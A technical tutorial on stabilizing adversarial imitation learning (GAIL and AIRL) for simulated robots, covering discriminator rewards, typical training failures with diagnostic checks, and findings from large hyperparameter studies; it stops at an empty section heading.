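# Stabilizing and scaling adversarial reward learning in practice

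## How a discriminator becomes a reward

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a skill from recordings called demonstrations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the term "expert" for the source of the recordings, whether a person or another program. Adversarial imitation methods train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and use its output as a reward for training the learner. These methods suit tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score, such as driving. The idea of training against a discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, for example, and a second learns to tell them from real photographs.

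### States, actions and occupancy

The Walker, a standard test in the MuJoCo physics simulator, is a two-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. At each time step the simulator supplies a state s, 17 numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion. The learner chooses an action a, 6 numbers that set the torques at the joints. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats until the robot falls or time runs out.

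In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulator also gives a reward r after every step, for example based on forward speed. The learner tries to maximize the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used γ = 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight.

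The occupancy measure records how often, with the same discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the total equal to one. The expected return of a policy is then the average reward under ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ. The policy enters that expression only through its occupancy measure. So if the learner's robot has the same occupancy measure as the expert's, it earns the same expected return under any reward that depends on states and actions, including a reward that nobody has managed to write down. This is why adversarial methods aim at occupancy. Nothing gets lost in the translation either, since each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy.

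### Behavioral cloning and its errors

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It trains a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's state, much as an image classifier is trained on labels, and it needs no simulator. But the network trains only on states the expert visited, and at run time it has to act in states produced by its own actions. If a robot leans a little too far, and the demonstrations contain no such posture, the network predicts the next action less accurately and the lean grows.

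*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on a clone's mistakes. If the clone errs with probability ε on the expert's states, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because it has T chances to make a first mistake and each can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the bound is 100 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if the clone stayed among the expert's states. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) extends the result to discounted returns, where the gap between expert and clone can grow with 1/(1 − γ)².

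Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger. It runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner reaches, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The error then grows only linearly with T if the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. DAgger requires an expert to be available during training. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without some such assumption about recovery, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

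More recent theory is more favorable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximizes the log-probability of the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains it and uses the same parameters at every time step, the number of demonstrations required grows linearly with the length of the task. In the paper's Walker experiments, with rewards rescaled for episode length, the clone's shortfall did not grow as episodes got longer. For experts that act randomly, however, the quadratic growth can return. How badly errors compound therefore depends on the task, the loss and the expert, so it is worth trying cloning before assuming that it will fail.

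### The training loop

Adversarial imitation deals with the mismatch by letting the learner act and comparing what it visits with what the expert visited. One round goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator D by cross-entropy: adjust its weights to increase the average of log D over expert pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's pairs.
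3. Pass the policy's pairs through the updated discriminator and convert each output into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards.
5. Start again with the new policy.

Early in training the robot mostly falls over, and the discriminator can separate the two sets of data by posture alone. Upright states get a higher reward than fallen ones, so the policy learns to stay upright. After that the discriminator has to rely on finer differences, such as the timing of a stride.

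Step 4 uses standard reinforcement learning methods. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the policy also chooses the first action. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. The policy network is called the actor, and a second network, the critic, estimates Q or V from experience. The update makes actions with a high estimated advantage more likely. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Many later systems use off-policy algorithms, which also learn from data that earlier policies collected.

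The Q-function also gives the method an advantage over cloning. A torque that brings a leaning robot back to a normal stride leads to expert-like states for many steps, and Q adds up the rewards for all of them. Cloning fits each step separately, and its loss has no term for an action's later consequences.

### Why the logit is a log density ratio

What does the discriminator's output measure? Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure. Given equal amounts of expert and policy data, the contribution of a single pair (s, a) to the objective in step 2 is

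ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D).

A flexible enough discriminator can set D separately for each pair. The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The expression is concave in D, so this is the maximum. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator and leaves the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, so the logit of the ideal discriminator, log D − log(1 − D), equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). This holds only for equal amounts of expert and policy data. With k times as much policy data as expert data, every logit drops by log k. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, accordingly filled each discriminator batch with the same number of expert and policy pairs.

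Suppose D = 0.9 for some combination of posture and torque. The density ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the expert visits this pair nine times as often as the policy. The reward in GAIL, the method of Ho and Ermon, is −log(1 − D), here −log 0.1 or about 2.30. Other formulas give different rewards for the same D, and the simplest of them uses the logit, here log 9 or about 2.20.

A high reward draws the policy toward pairs it visits too rarely. As it visits them more, the ratio falls toward 1 and D falls toward 0.5. If the two occupancy measures are equal, D is 0.5 for every pair, so the logit is always 0 and the GAIL reward is always log 2, about 0.69.

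### GAIL and AIRL

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that the expert seems to be maximizing. Many older methods of that kind had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem again and again as they revised the reward. Ho and Ermon wanted the policy and had no use for the reward as such. They proved that inferring a reward and then optimizing it amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, with the penalty on the inferred reward determining what "close" means. They then chose a penalty for which the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded and symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The best achievable cross-entropy of a discriminator gives exactly this divergence, up to constants. The algorithm that follows alternates a gradient step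 on the discriminator with a TRPO step on the policy. (In the original paper D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, and log D is a cost. With D as the expert's probability, the same quantity is the reward −log(1 − D).)

On the Walker, where the expert scored 6,717 and a random policy about 1, Ho and Ermon varied the number of demonstrations, each of about 50 state-action pairs:

| Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
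|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 4,878 |
| 11 | 5,947 | 6,850 |
| 18 | 1,264 | 6,965 |
| 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 |

The cloning scores are erratic, and some of the scatter may be luck, since each score appears to come from 50 episodes of a single trained policy. The gap at four demonstrations is too large to dismiss as luck. On Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target, cloning did better than GAIL. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67, compared with −4 for the expert. GAIL also needed to interact with the environment during training, which cloning did not. Its Walker runs took 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million in all.

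Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, has a different aim. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that one could keep and use to train a new policy after the environment had changed. GAIL's discriminator cannot supply it, because when training succeeds its output is 0.5 everywhere. AIRL gets around this by building the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

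D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)),

where s′ is the next state. The policy provides the number π(a|s), so only f has to be learned. The logit works out to f − log π(a|s), and AIRL uses it as the reward. At the optimum D is still 0.5, but now that forces f to equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. The discriminator's output is flat while f still holds information about what the expert prefers.

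That information is the advantage of each action, and it depends on the environment in which the expert acted: the best torque for a robot with sound legs may be useless to one with a damaged leg. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Over an episode, the h terms cancel in sequence and leave only −h(s₀), which no action can change. The h terms can therefore absorb the environment-specific part of f without changing which policy is best, leaving g as the portable reward. If the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states satisfy a technical condition on how they connect, then g recovers the true reward up to a constant and h recovers the value function.

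Fu and colleagues tested this on a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. They disabled and shrank two of its legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with −59 for a GAIL policy transferred from the intact ant and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. When training and test conditions were the same, AIRL with an unrestricted g(s, a) performed about as well as GAIL. Restricting g to the state cut AIRL's score on the Half-Cheetah running task from 1,840 to 892. Someone who only needs a policy has little reason to accept that loss, and later comparisons often use "AIRL" to mean the logit reward alone, without the special discriminator.

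### A reward from few demonstrations that keeps changing

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given, fixed reward function, but here the reward is estimated from little data. Four of Ho and Ermon's Walker demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, while the policy produced 50,000 in every iteration. Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations and kept every twentieth pair, which leaves about 550 pairs if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. In a space of 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, the policy will almost never hit a demonstrated pair exactly. A large enough network can therefore learn a D near 1 on the few hundred demonstrated pairs and near 0 everywhere else. This would achieve a very low cross-entropy loss, but the reward would be useless because a decent stride and a fall would score nearly the same. The derivation above concerns the expert's true occupancy measure,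 which the sample approximates poorly. Ho and Ermon similarly noted that, to match the sample exactly, the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations.

Each discriminator update also changes the reward for the same behavior, while the critic's estimates still reflect earlier rewards. The standard convergence argument, as Chirra and colleagues state it, assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, but practical systems take only a few gradient steps. Orsini and colleagues saw one consequence when they pretrained the policy with behavioral cloning. The policy started far better than a random one but usually got worse soon after, because its updates relied on a randomly initialized critic and discriminator. In most environments, pretraining improved overall results very little.

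## How adversarial training fails and how each failure shows

Near-perfect discriminator accuracy is normal at the start of training, when the policy mostly falls over. If it persists, the discriminator may have memorized the demonstrations or found an artifact in them, or the policy may not be improving. The loss curve looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

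### Memorized demonstrations

For the Walker, a discriminator with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 72,000 weights, or 130 for each of the roughly 550 expert pairs that Orsini and colleagues used. It can therefore memorize the pairs. If it does, the reward is high only in a narrow peak around each one.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) describes an overfitting cascade, in which a peak in the discriminator D passes to the critic and then to the policy. Suppose D is 0.99 on a demonstrated pair and 0.01 right beside it. The GAIL reward is then 4.6 on the pair and 0.01 beside it. In most off-policy methods, the critic's target is one step's reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state, so the peak enters the target at full height and creates a peak in the Q-function.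 Summing rewards over a whole episode would dilute the peak, because a single 4.6 matters little among a thousand other rewards. A deterministic policy, which outputs one action per state, follows the slope of Q with respect to the action, so it climbs the peak whether or not the action leads anywhere useful. The critic's training also suffers, because the outlying value appears sometimes in its prediction and sometimes in its target.

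Blondé and colleagues tested off-policy GAIL on six MuJoCo tasks, with at most ten demonstrations of about 50 pairs each. On every task but the easiest, adding a gradient penalty, which smooths the discriminator, raised performance from very poor to near-expert. The penalty mattered much less in on-policy GAIL, where the agent reached peak performance without it, and did so sooner on two tasks. This fits the cascade, because the on-policy version has no critic that learns from its own estimates. But the two versions also train the discriminator on different policy data, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect. Orsini and colleagues, who tuned far more settings, got excellent results on easier tasks with no explicit regularizer, so memorization does not always do this much damage.

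Some systems feed expert transitions to the critic along with the policy's own. When Orsini and colleagues tried this on the Humanoid task, even one expert transition for every 256 from the policy significantly hurt performance. They suspect that an overfitted discriminator gives expert transitions rewards that are too high.

Measuring the discriminator's accuracy on demonstrations held out of training shows whether it has memorized the training demonstrations. Holding out whole trajectories works best, because two pairs from the same stride are nearly identical. If the discriminator's output D averages 0.95 on the training demonstrations, 0.2 on the held-out ones and 0.1 on the policy's data, the discriminator has memorized the training demonstrations. If D also averages 0.95 on the held-out demonstrations, the discriminator has learned something that all the demonstrations share.

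That shared feature may have nothing to do with skill. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, describe a case in humanoid robotics where engineers map recorded human motion onto a robot's body before training. The mapping can make the feet slide along the floor or sink into it. A simulated robot cannot reproduce such motion, so the discriminator can still tell the reference clips from the robot's motion, however well the robot walks. The discriminator also passes the test on held-out clips because they have the same flaws. Irrelevant visual features can cause the same problem in tasks with image inputs.

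Zhang and colleagues diagnose discriminator saturation from a lasting gap between the logits of expert and policy samples. Logits are more informative here than accuracy. Policy samples with logits of −5 and −10 both count as correctly classified, but their GAIL rewards are 0.007 and 0.00005. A policy whose samples all lie in that range receives almost no reward and has little to learn from.

### Oscillation

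The discriminator and the policy can also chase each other without settling. The simplest game that behaves this way has two players, who choose the numbers x and y. The first tries to make the product xy small and the second tries to make it large. Let x stand for how much further forward the policy leans than the expert, and y for how strongly the reward punishes leaning forward. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, the policy leans like the expert and the reward is indifferent to lean. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

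x ← x − 0.1y,  y ← y + 0.1x.

Start with x = 1 and y = 0, so that the policy leans too far forward. The punishment y grows and the policy straightens up. But when x reaches zero, y is near its maximum, so the policy keeps going and ends up leaning backward. Then y falls, turns negative, and the whole movement repeats in the other direction. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²),

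because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. One lap around the equilibrium takes 63 steps and ends 37% further out.

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. With steps of 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and still ends 3% further out. If the players take turns, as the discriminator and the policy do in the usual training loop, the spiral becomes a closed loop. Damping brings the players to rest. Subtracting 0.1y² from the second player's objective, with simultaneous steps of 0.1, shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 0.5% per step on average. Penalties that smooth the discriminator work in much the same way.

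*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three typical instabilities of generative adversarial networks: cycling, divergence, and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. It attributes cycling to non-convex losses. Non-convex losses may well make cycling worse, but the xy game cycles even though each player's loss is linear in that player's own variable.

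An entropy bonus can also keep GAIL from settling on the expert's behavior. Many implementations add this bonus, which rewards the policy for taking more random actions, to encourage exploration. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) modeled training as a system of differential equations and examined the state in which the policy equals the expert and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The discriminator's reward is flat there, so only the entropy bonus affects the policy, pushing it toward more random actions. The policy therefore drifts away from the expert even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Without the bonus, the state is an equilibrium. The system might come to rest at a slightly more random policy nearby, so the result does not prove that training must cycle. Luo and colleagues observed oscillating returns on MuJoCo tasks and reduced the oscillation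 by adding a loss term derived from control theory.

A discriminator trained only on recent policy data can also forget old mistakes. It may stop penalizing a mistake that the policy no longer makes, and the policy can then start making it again. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models against a discriminator, treats forgetting and cycling between behaviors as common failures and mixes old samples with new ones to reduce them.

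When training oscillates, the logs show the return repeatedly rising and falling, and the logits swing with it. This is easier to see in single runs than in an average over several random seeds, where swings that happen at different times cancel out. Oscillation can be confirmed by saving a batch of policy data periodically and scoring all the old batches with the current discriminator. If an old batch's scores fall and later rise again, the reward is cycling, whereas an overfitted discriminator would keep scoring the old batches low.

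### Exploding gradients with deterministic policies

Some runs collapse early and never recover, rather than swinging. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this with three algorithms that train deterministic policies and two that train stochastic ones. They ran each algorithm 11 times on the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker tasks, changing only the random seed. On average, more than 36% of the deterministic runs diverged. All the stochastic runs converged, but about ten times more slowly than the successful deterministic ones. A shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the divergence, because the expert data contained a million points.

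Their analysis treats a deterministic policy as the limit of a Gaussian policy with mean h(s) as its covariance Σ shrinks to zero. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean is Σ⁻¹(a − h(s)). In one dimension, if the policy misses the expert's action by 0.1, this gradient is 10 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 1,000 for a standard deviation of 0.01. Under the theorem, if the discriminator is optimal and the policy's action differs from the expert's, the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows without bound as Σ goes to zero. This happens with at least the probability of such a mismatch. If Σ stays fixed, the gradient stays bounded. A corollary extends the result to imperfect discriminators whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1.

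Wang and colleagues conclude that explosion is inevitable for deterministic policies, but the theorem only weakly supports this because its formula also contains the policy's probability density at the expert's action. With a miss of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the expert's action lies ten standard deviations from the mean, so the density contains the factor e⁻⁵⁰. Even multiplied by the factor of 1,000 (0.1/0.01²), this leaves the whole expression tiny.

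The experiments are better evidence. On the Walker, policy gradients exploded in 4 of the 11 runs with SD3, the most recent of the deterministic algorithms, but remained stable under PPO, a stochastic method. In several deterministic runs, D also came very close to 1, where the GAIL reward −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. Capping the reward at 5, which it reaches at D = 0.993, led to far fewer failures, so the unbounded reward is probably a large part of the problem. Deterministic policies can work, since Blondé and colleagues trained them to near-expert level with a smoothed discriminator. Orsini and colleagues found little overall difference between two deterministic off-policy algorithms and a stochastic one.

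Recording the size of the policy gradient before clipping and the largest reward in each batch helps reveal the failure. In an explosion, the gradient jumps by orders of magnitude and the return drops to zero and stays there, usually in only some seeds. Stochastic policies can fail this way too because, as Blondé and colleagues point out, one that collapses onto a single action per state is effectively deterministic. A fall in the policy's entropy is an early warning. For a Gaussian policy with the Walker's six action dimensions, entropy falls by about 14 nats when every standard deviation shrinks tenfold.

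### Healthy curves and a poor policy

Theory predicts a discriminator loss near log 2 (0.69) and an accuracy near 50% when the policy matches the expert, but a discriminator that has learned very little produces the same values.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, ran into this with Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs from beneath the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. They trained GAIL in simulation for about 5 million steps with several stabilizing measures, including freezing the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's data rose above 75%. The training curves looked good, with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, but the policy played poorly. It drifted passively toward the center of the board, and when it played against itself,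 about 20% of episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for a behavioral clone. It still outscored the clone when the two played each other, by about 1.36 goals to 1.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took expert transitions, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the logit. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0, so the discriminator had picked up a sensible feature of expert play, staying close to the ball. But a rank correlation reflects only the order of the values, and the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which kept D between 0.50 and 0.52. With the GAIL reward, a step right next to the ball would earn 0.74 and a step far away 0.69.

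The experiment had a confound, so Sohm and colleagues do not blame the poor play on this narrow range. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second, while the GAIL policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator received the actions as input, so a simple rule such as "faster than 0.2" would have separated nearly all of the final policy's data from the expert's. Its accuracy of 55–60% therefore points to a discriminator that was too weak, perhaps because of the freezing rule, and is little evidence of whether the behavior matched. The results also come from a single trained policy.

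One can test for a weak discriminator by saving a batch of policy data and training a new discriminator from scratch to distinguish it from expert data, without regularization or other constraints, until accuracy on held-out data stops rising. If the new discriminator separates the two easily, the policy has not matched the expert. Probing the new discriminator then helps to find the difference. Sweeping one variable at a time can create combinations that never occur in play, however, so a surprising result is worth confirming on real transitions.

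The fault can also lie outside the discriminator. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a large model to put objects on a plate with a robot arm, which it controlled from camera images and written instructions. The model succeeded 26.2% of the time before adversarial training. In one early run, the discriminator reached an accuracy of 0.998 and the success rate ended at 25.4%. With weaker discriminators, whose accuracies were between 0.7 and 0.8, it stayed at about 26%. Success reached 68.8% only in a run that kept one of these weaker discriminators and raised the policy's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The runs differed in length, so this was not a clean comparison. But at the low learning rate, even a policy trained directly on the teacher's scores for each action reached only 28.1%, which suggests that the policy updates were too small.

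Zhu and Wang also ran a control with random rewards. Success during training still peaked at 42%, so a single high point on a noisy curve doesn't prove imitation. Even in their better runs, the discriminator received only eight joint positions and no information about the object, so the arm could move like the teacher's and still fail the task. In the run with 68.8% success, only 46.5% of episodes ended with the object still on the plate, and in one episode the arm put it there and then took it away.

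### Symptoms, causes and checks

Most of the symptoms below appear in logs of the policy's entropy and the discriminator's logits, with the logits plotted as separate histograms for training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations and current policy data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Logits high on training demonstrations, low on held-out ones | Memorized demonstrations | Look for Q-values far above the returns the policy actually collects |
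| Logits high on all demonstrations and low on policy data, long after the start | An artifact in the demonstrations, or a policy that is not improving | Remove or sweep input features one at a time; try a higher policy learning rate |
| Return and logits rise and fall repeatedly | Oscillation or forgetting | Score saved batches of old policy data with the current discriminator |
| Return drops to zero early in some seeds and stays there | Exploding gradients | Plot the policy gradient before clipping and the largest reward per batch |
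| Policy entropy falls fast while the return stalls | Policy collapsed onto a peak in the Q-function | Check whether Q drops sharply when the action changes slightly |
| All logits near zero, poor behavior | Weak discriminator, or inputs that omit part of the task | Train a new discriminator from scratch on saved data; list what its inputs leave out |

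## Which choices matter most in controlled comparisons

An adversarial imitation system has dozens of settings, and testing one while the rest stay fixed can mislead. For example, Orsini and colleagues found that a discriminator without regularization (any technique that keeps it from overfitting) did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while with most regularizers the learning rate made little difference. Comparing regularized and unregularized discriminators at a single, higher learning rate would therefore exaggerate the benefit of regularizing. Their study, which trained more than 500,000 agents, is the largest attempt to avoid this problem and remains the main evidence on which settings are most worth tuning.

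### Half a million trained agents

Orsini and colleagues wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, from the reinforcement learning algorithm and the reward formula down to the width of each network. For every training run, the program picked a value for each choice at random from a short list, independently of the others. Most variants of GAIL and AIRL are combinations of these choices, so the study compares individual choices more than named methods.

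Five of the ten tasks are MuJoCo locomotion tasks: Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Their demonstrations came from a program trained on the true reward. The other five use Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that has to turn a pen to a given orientation, open a door or hammer in a nail. The door and hammer tasks each count twice, once with machine-generated demonstrations and once with human ones.

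The researchers ran a "wide" sweep of 12,083 random configurations on every task. They then removed the options that clearly did badly and ran a "main" sweep of 25,334 configurations per task, which is the basis for most of their conclusions. They tested a further 7,991 per task to study batch sizes and data reuse, and ran smaller experiments to follow up on particular questions.

Each run's score is the policy's average true return over ten tests during the run, each lasting 50 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Faster learning therefore raises the score. A policy that stays at the random level for half the run and then jumps to the expert's level scores about 0.5, the same as one that quickly gets halfway to the expert's level and never improves further.

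To compare reinforcement learning algorithms, for example, they grouped the runs of the wide sweep by algorithm, giving about 3,000 configurations per algorithm and task. They then reported the 95th percentile of each group, roughly its 150th best score. An average would mostly reflect bad configurations that nobody would use, and the single best score could be luck. The 95th percentile approximates the best score one can expect from tuning everything else with 13 random trials, since the chance that all 13 fall below it is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. An option that needs carefully matched settings does poorly on this measure even if its best result is excellent. Picking the best of 13 also requires knowing the true return, which practitioners usually don't know.

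The 95th percentile over all configurations rose sharply between the two sweeps:

| Task | Wide sweep | Main sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Pen, machine demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Door, machine demonstrations | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Hammer, machine demonstrations | 0.34 | 0.77 |

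Sensible ranges clearly help a lot, especially on the harder tasks. On Humanoid, nine out of ten configurations in the wide sweep finished training at or below 6% of the expert's level. But the researchers narrowed many ranges at once, dropping PPO (the only algorithm of the four that learns mainly from fresh data), one badly behaved reward formula, small critics and extreme discount factors. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from algorithmic choices and how much from details.

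### Where tuning paid off

Observation normalization rescales each input to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Orsini and colleagues compared three options: no normalization, fixed statistics computed from the demonstrations, and running statistics computed from the policy's own data. This choice often affected performance much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. No option was best on every task, and normalization made performance worse on some tasks.

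They don't explain why, but the narrow range of the demonstrations may be part of the reason. If the expert's torso angle has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, fixed statistics turn a learner's lean of 0.5 radians into an input of about 25, far outside the range of the demonstrations. Running statistics avoid this at first, but they shift as the policy changes, which also shifts the inputs to the policy, the critic and the discriminator. On a new task, it makes sense to try all three options early. On the Ant, the best option also depended on the discriminator's regularizer, so it makes sense to try them again if the regularizer changes.

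The discount factor γ was among the most important numerical settings. Values of 0.97 and 0.99 worked on all tasks, and the researchers dropped 0.9 and 0.997 after the wide sweep. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the values that worked correspond to horizons of about 33 and 100 steps, and the dropped values to about 10 and 333. Ho and Ermon originally used 0.995, which lies between 0.99 and 0.997, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

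Larger critic networks did significantly better, while the size of the policy network hardly mattered. This is consistent with the critic's task being harder, since it must predict long sums of a changing reward. Several other details made little difference, including the scale of the discriminator's initial output weights and gradient clipping in one of the algorithms. Testing the policy without its exploration noise helped and requires no extra computation.

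The study's best overall configuration is a reasonable starting point. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a discount factor of 0.97. The policy and critic have two hidden layers of 256 units, and the discriminator has one hidden layer of 64. On the Walker, this discriminator has about 1,600 weights, compared with 72,000 for one with two layers of 256. Orsini and colleagues ran this configuration with 30 random seeds and got very competitive results. They adjusted only the discriminator's learning rate and the observation normalization to suit the task and regularizer.

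### Human and machine-generated demonstrations

The door and hammer tasks allow a direct comparison because the simulator and true reward stay the same and only the demonstrations differ. The next table shows approximate true returns, converted from the normalized scores at the end of training in the main sweep.

| Task and demonstrations | Demonstrator | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Best run |
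|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, machine | 2,882 | 2,100 | 2,600 | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| Door, human | 796 | 200 | 700 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Hammer, machine | 12,794 | 13,800 | 16,200 | 17,600 | 18,700 |
| Hammer, human | 3,071 | 1,300 | 3,600 | 9,900 | 18,300 |

The best runs with human demonstrations perform about as well as the best runs with artificial ones, so human demonstrations can be good enough to learn these tasks. But far fewer configurations succeed with them. Some of this gap must come from the demonstrations, since the human ones score much lower on the true reward, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer recordings are failed attempts. The best runs are also the luckiest of 25,334 configurations, selected by their true return, which a practitioner would not have.

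The ranking of options also changed between machine-generated and human demonstrations. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped with most machine-generated demonstrations but hurt with human ones. A different reward formula, smaller discriminators, lower discriminator learning rates and more regularization also worked better with human data.

Orsini and colleagues point to how people behave during a recording. A person may hold still while thinking, so the usual recorded action in a given position is to do nothing, and the important movement is rare. The people also decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, whereas a simulated episode always lasts exactly 200. The learner may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed. Its actions will then differ from the human's even when it follows the same path, which may be why hiding the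 actions from the discriminator helps. Two tasks are too few to show that human demonstrations always call for a discriminator that ignores actions, but a ranking of methods based only on machine-generated demonstrations is weak evidence about how the methods would rank on human ones.

Sohm and colleagues found similar quirks when they recorded 27 minutes of people playing Klask on a physical robot. The human episodes average about 727 steps, while their simulator ends an episode after 250. They also had to reconstruct the players' actions from changes in position, so the peg's velocity nearly determines the action, and they therefore hid the velocities from their behavioral clone. A discriminator that receives both velocities and actions could use this relation to recognize human data without learning anything about good play.

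### Two verdicts from one comparison

A random sweep shows which design choices tend to work, but someone choosing between complete methods may prefer a comparison that tunes each method separately with the same effort. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) makes this kind of comparison, and the paper's two versions reach opposite conclusions.

The 2021 version built adversarial and non-adversarial methods on PPO and tuned each one automatically, with 20 evaluations per method. It tested them on four locomotion tasks in PyBullet, a free physics simulator, using five random seeds. Its main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods first.

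For the 2023 version, Arulkumaran and Lillrank reimplemented six algorithms, converted three to off-policy learning and built everything on SAC. They switched to MuJoCo tasks and expert trajectories from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data, and again gave every method the same tuning budget. This time GAIL, with the improvements made since 2016, did consistently well across different numbers of demonstrations. AdRIL did about as well when it had more trajectories. It assigns rewards by a simple rule instead of training a discriminator network, and has only one important setting to tune. Behavioral cloning remained a strong baseline when there was more data.

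The later version deserves more weight because it is closer to how people now build these systems. We can't tell from it why the conclusion changed, since the reinforcement learning algorithm, the simulator, the demonstrations and GAIL all changed together. Anyone who cites the 2021 recommendation against adversarial methods should know that it came from on-policy implementations and that its own authors later revised it.

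Giving every method the same tuning budget is only one way to define a fair comparison. GAIL has two learners to tune, so 20 trials cover its settings more thinly than those of a simpler method. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used random searches of equal size for every method on most of its tasks. On MuJoCo, however, GAIL needed extensive searches over both its reinforcement learning and discriminator settings to perform satisfactorily. GAIL could therefore be a sensible choice for a team that can run hundreds of trials but not for one that can run only ten.

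### The "imitation" library and fixed-length episodes

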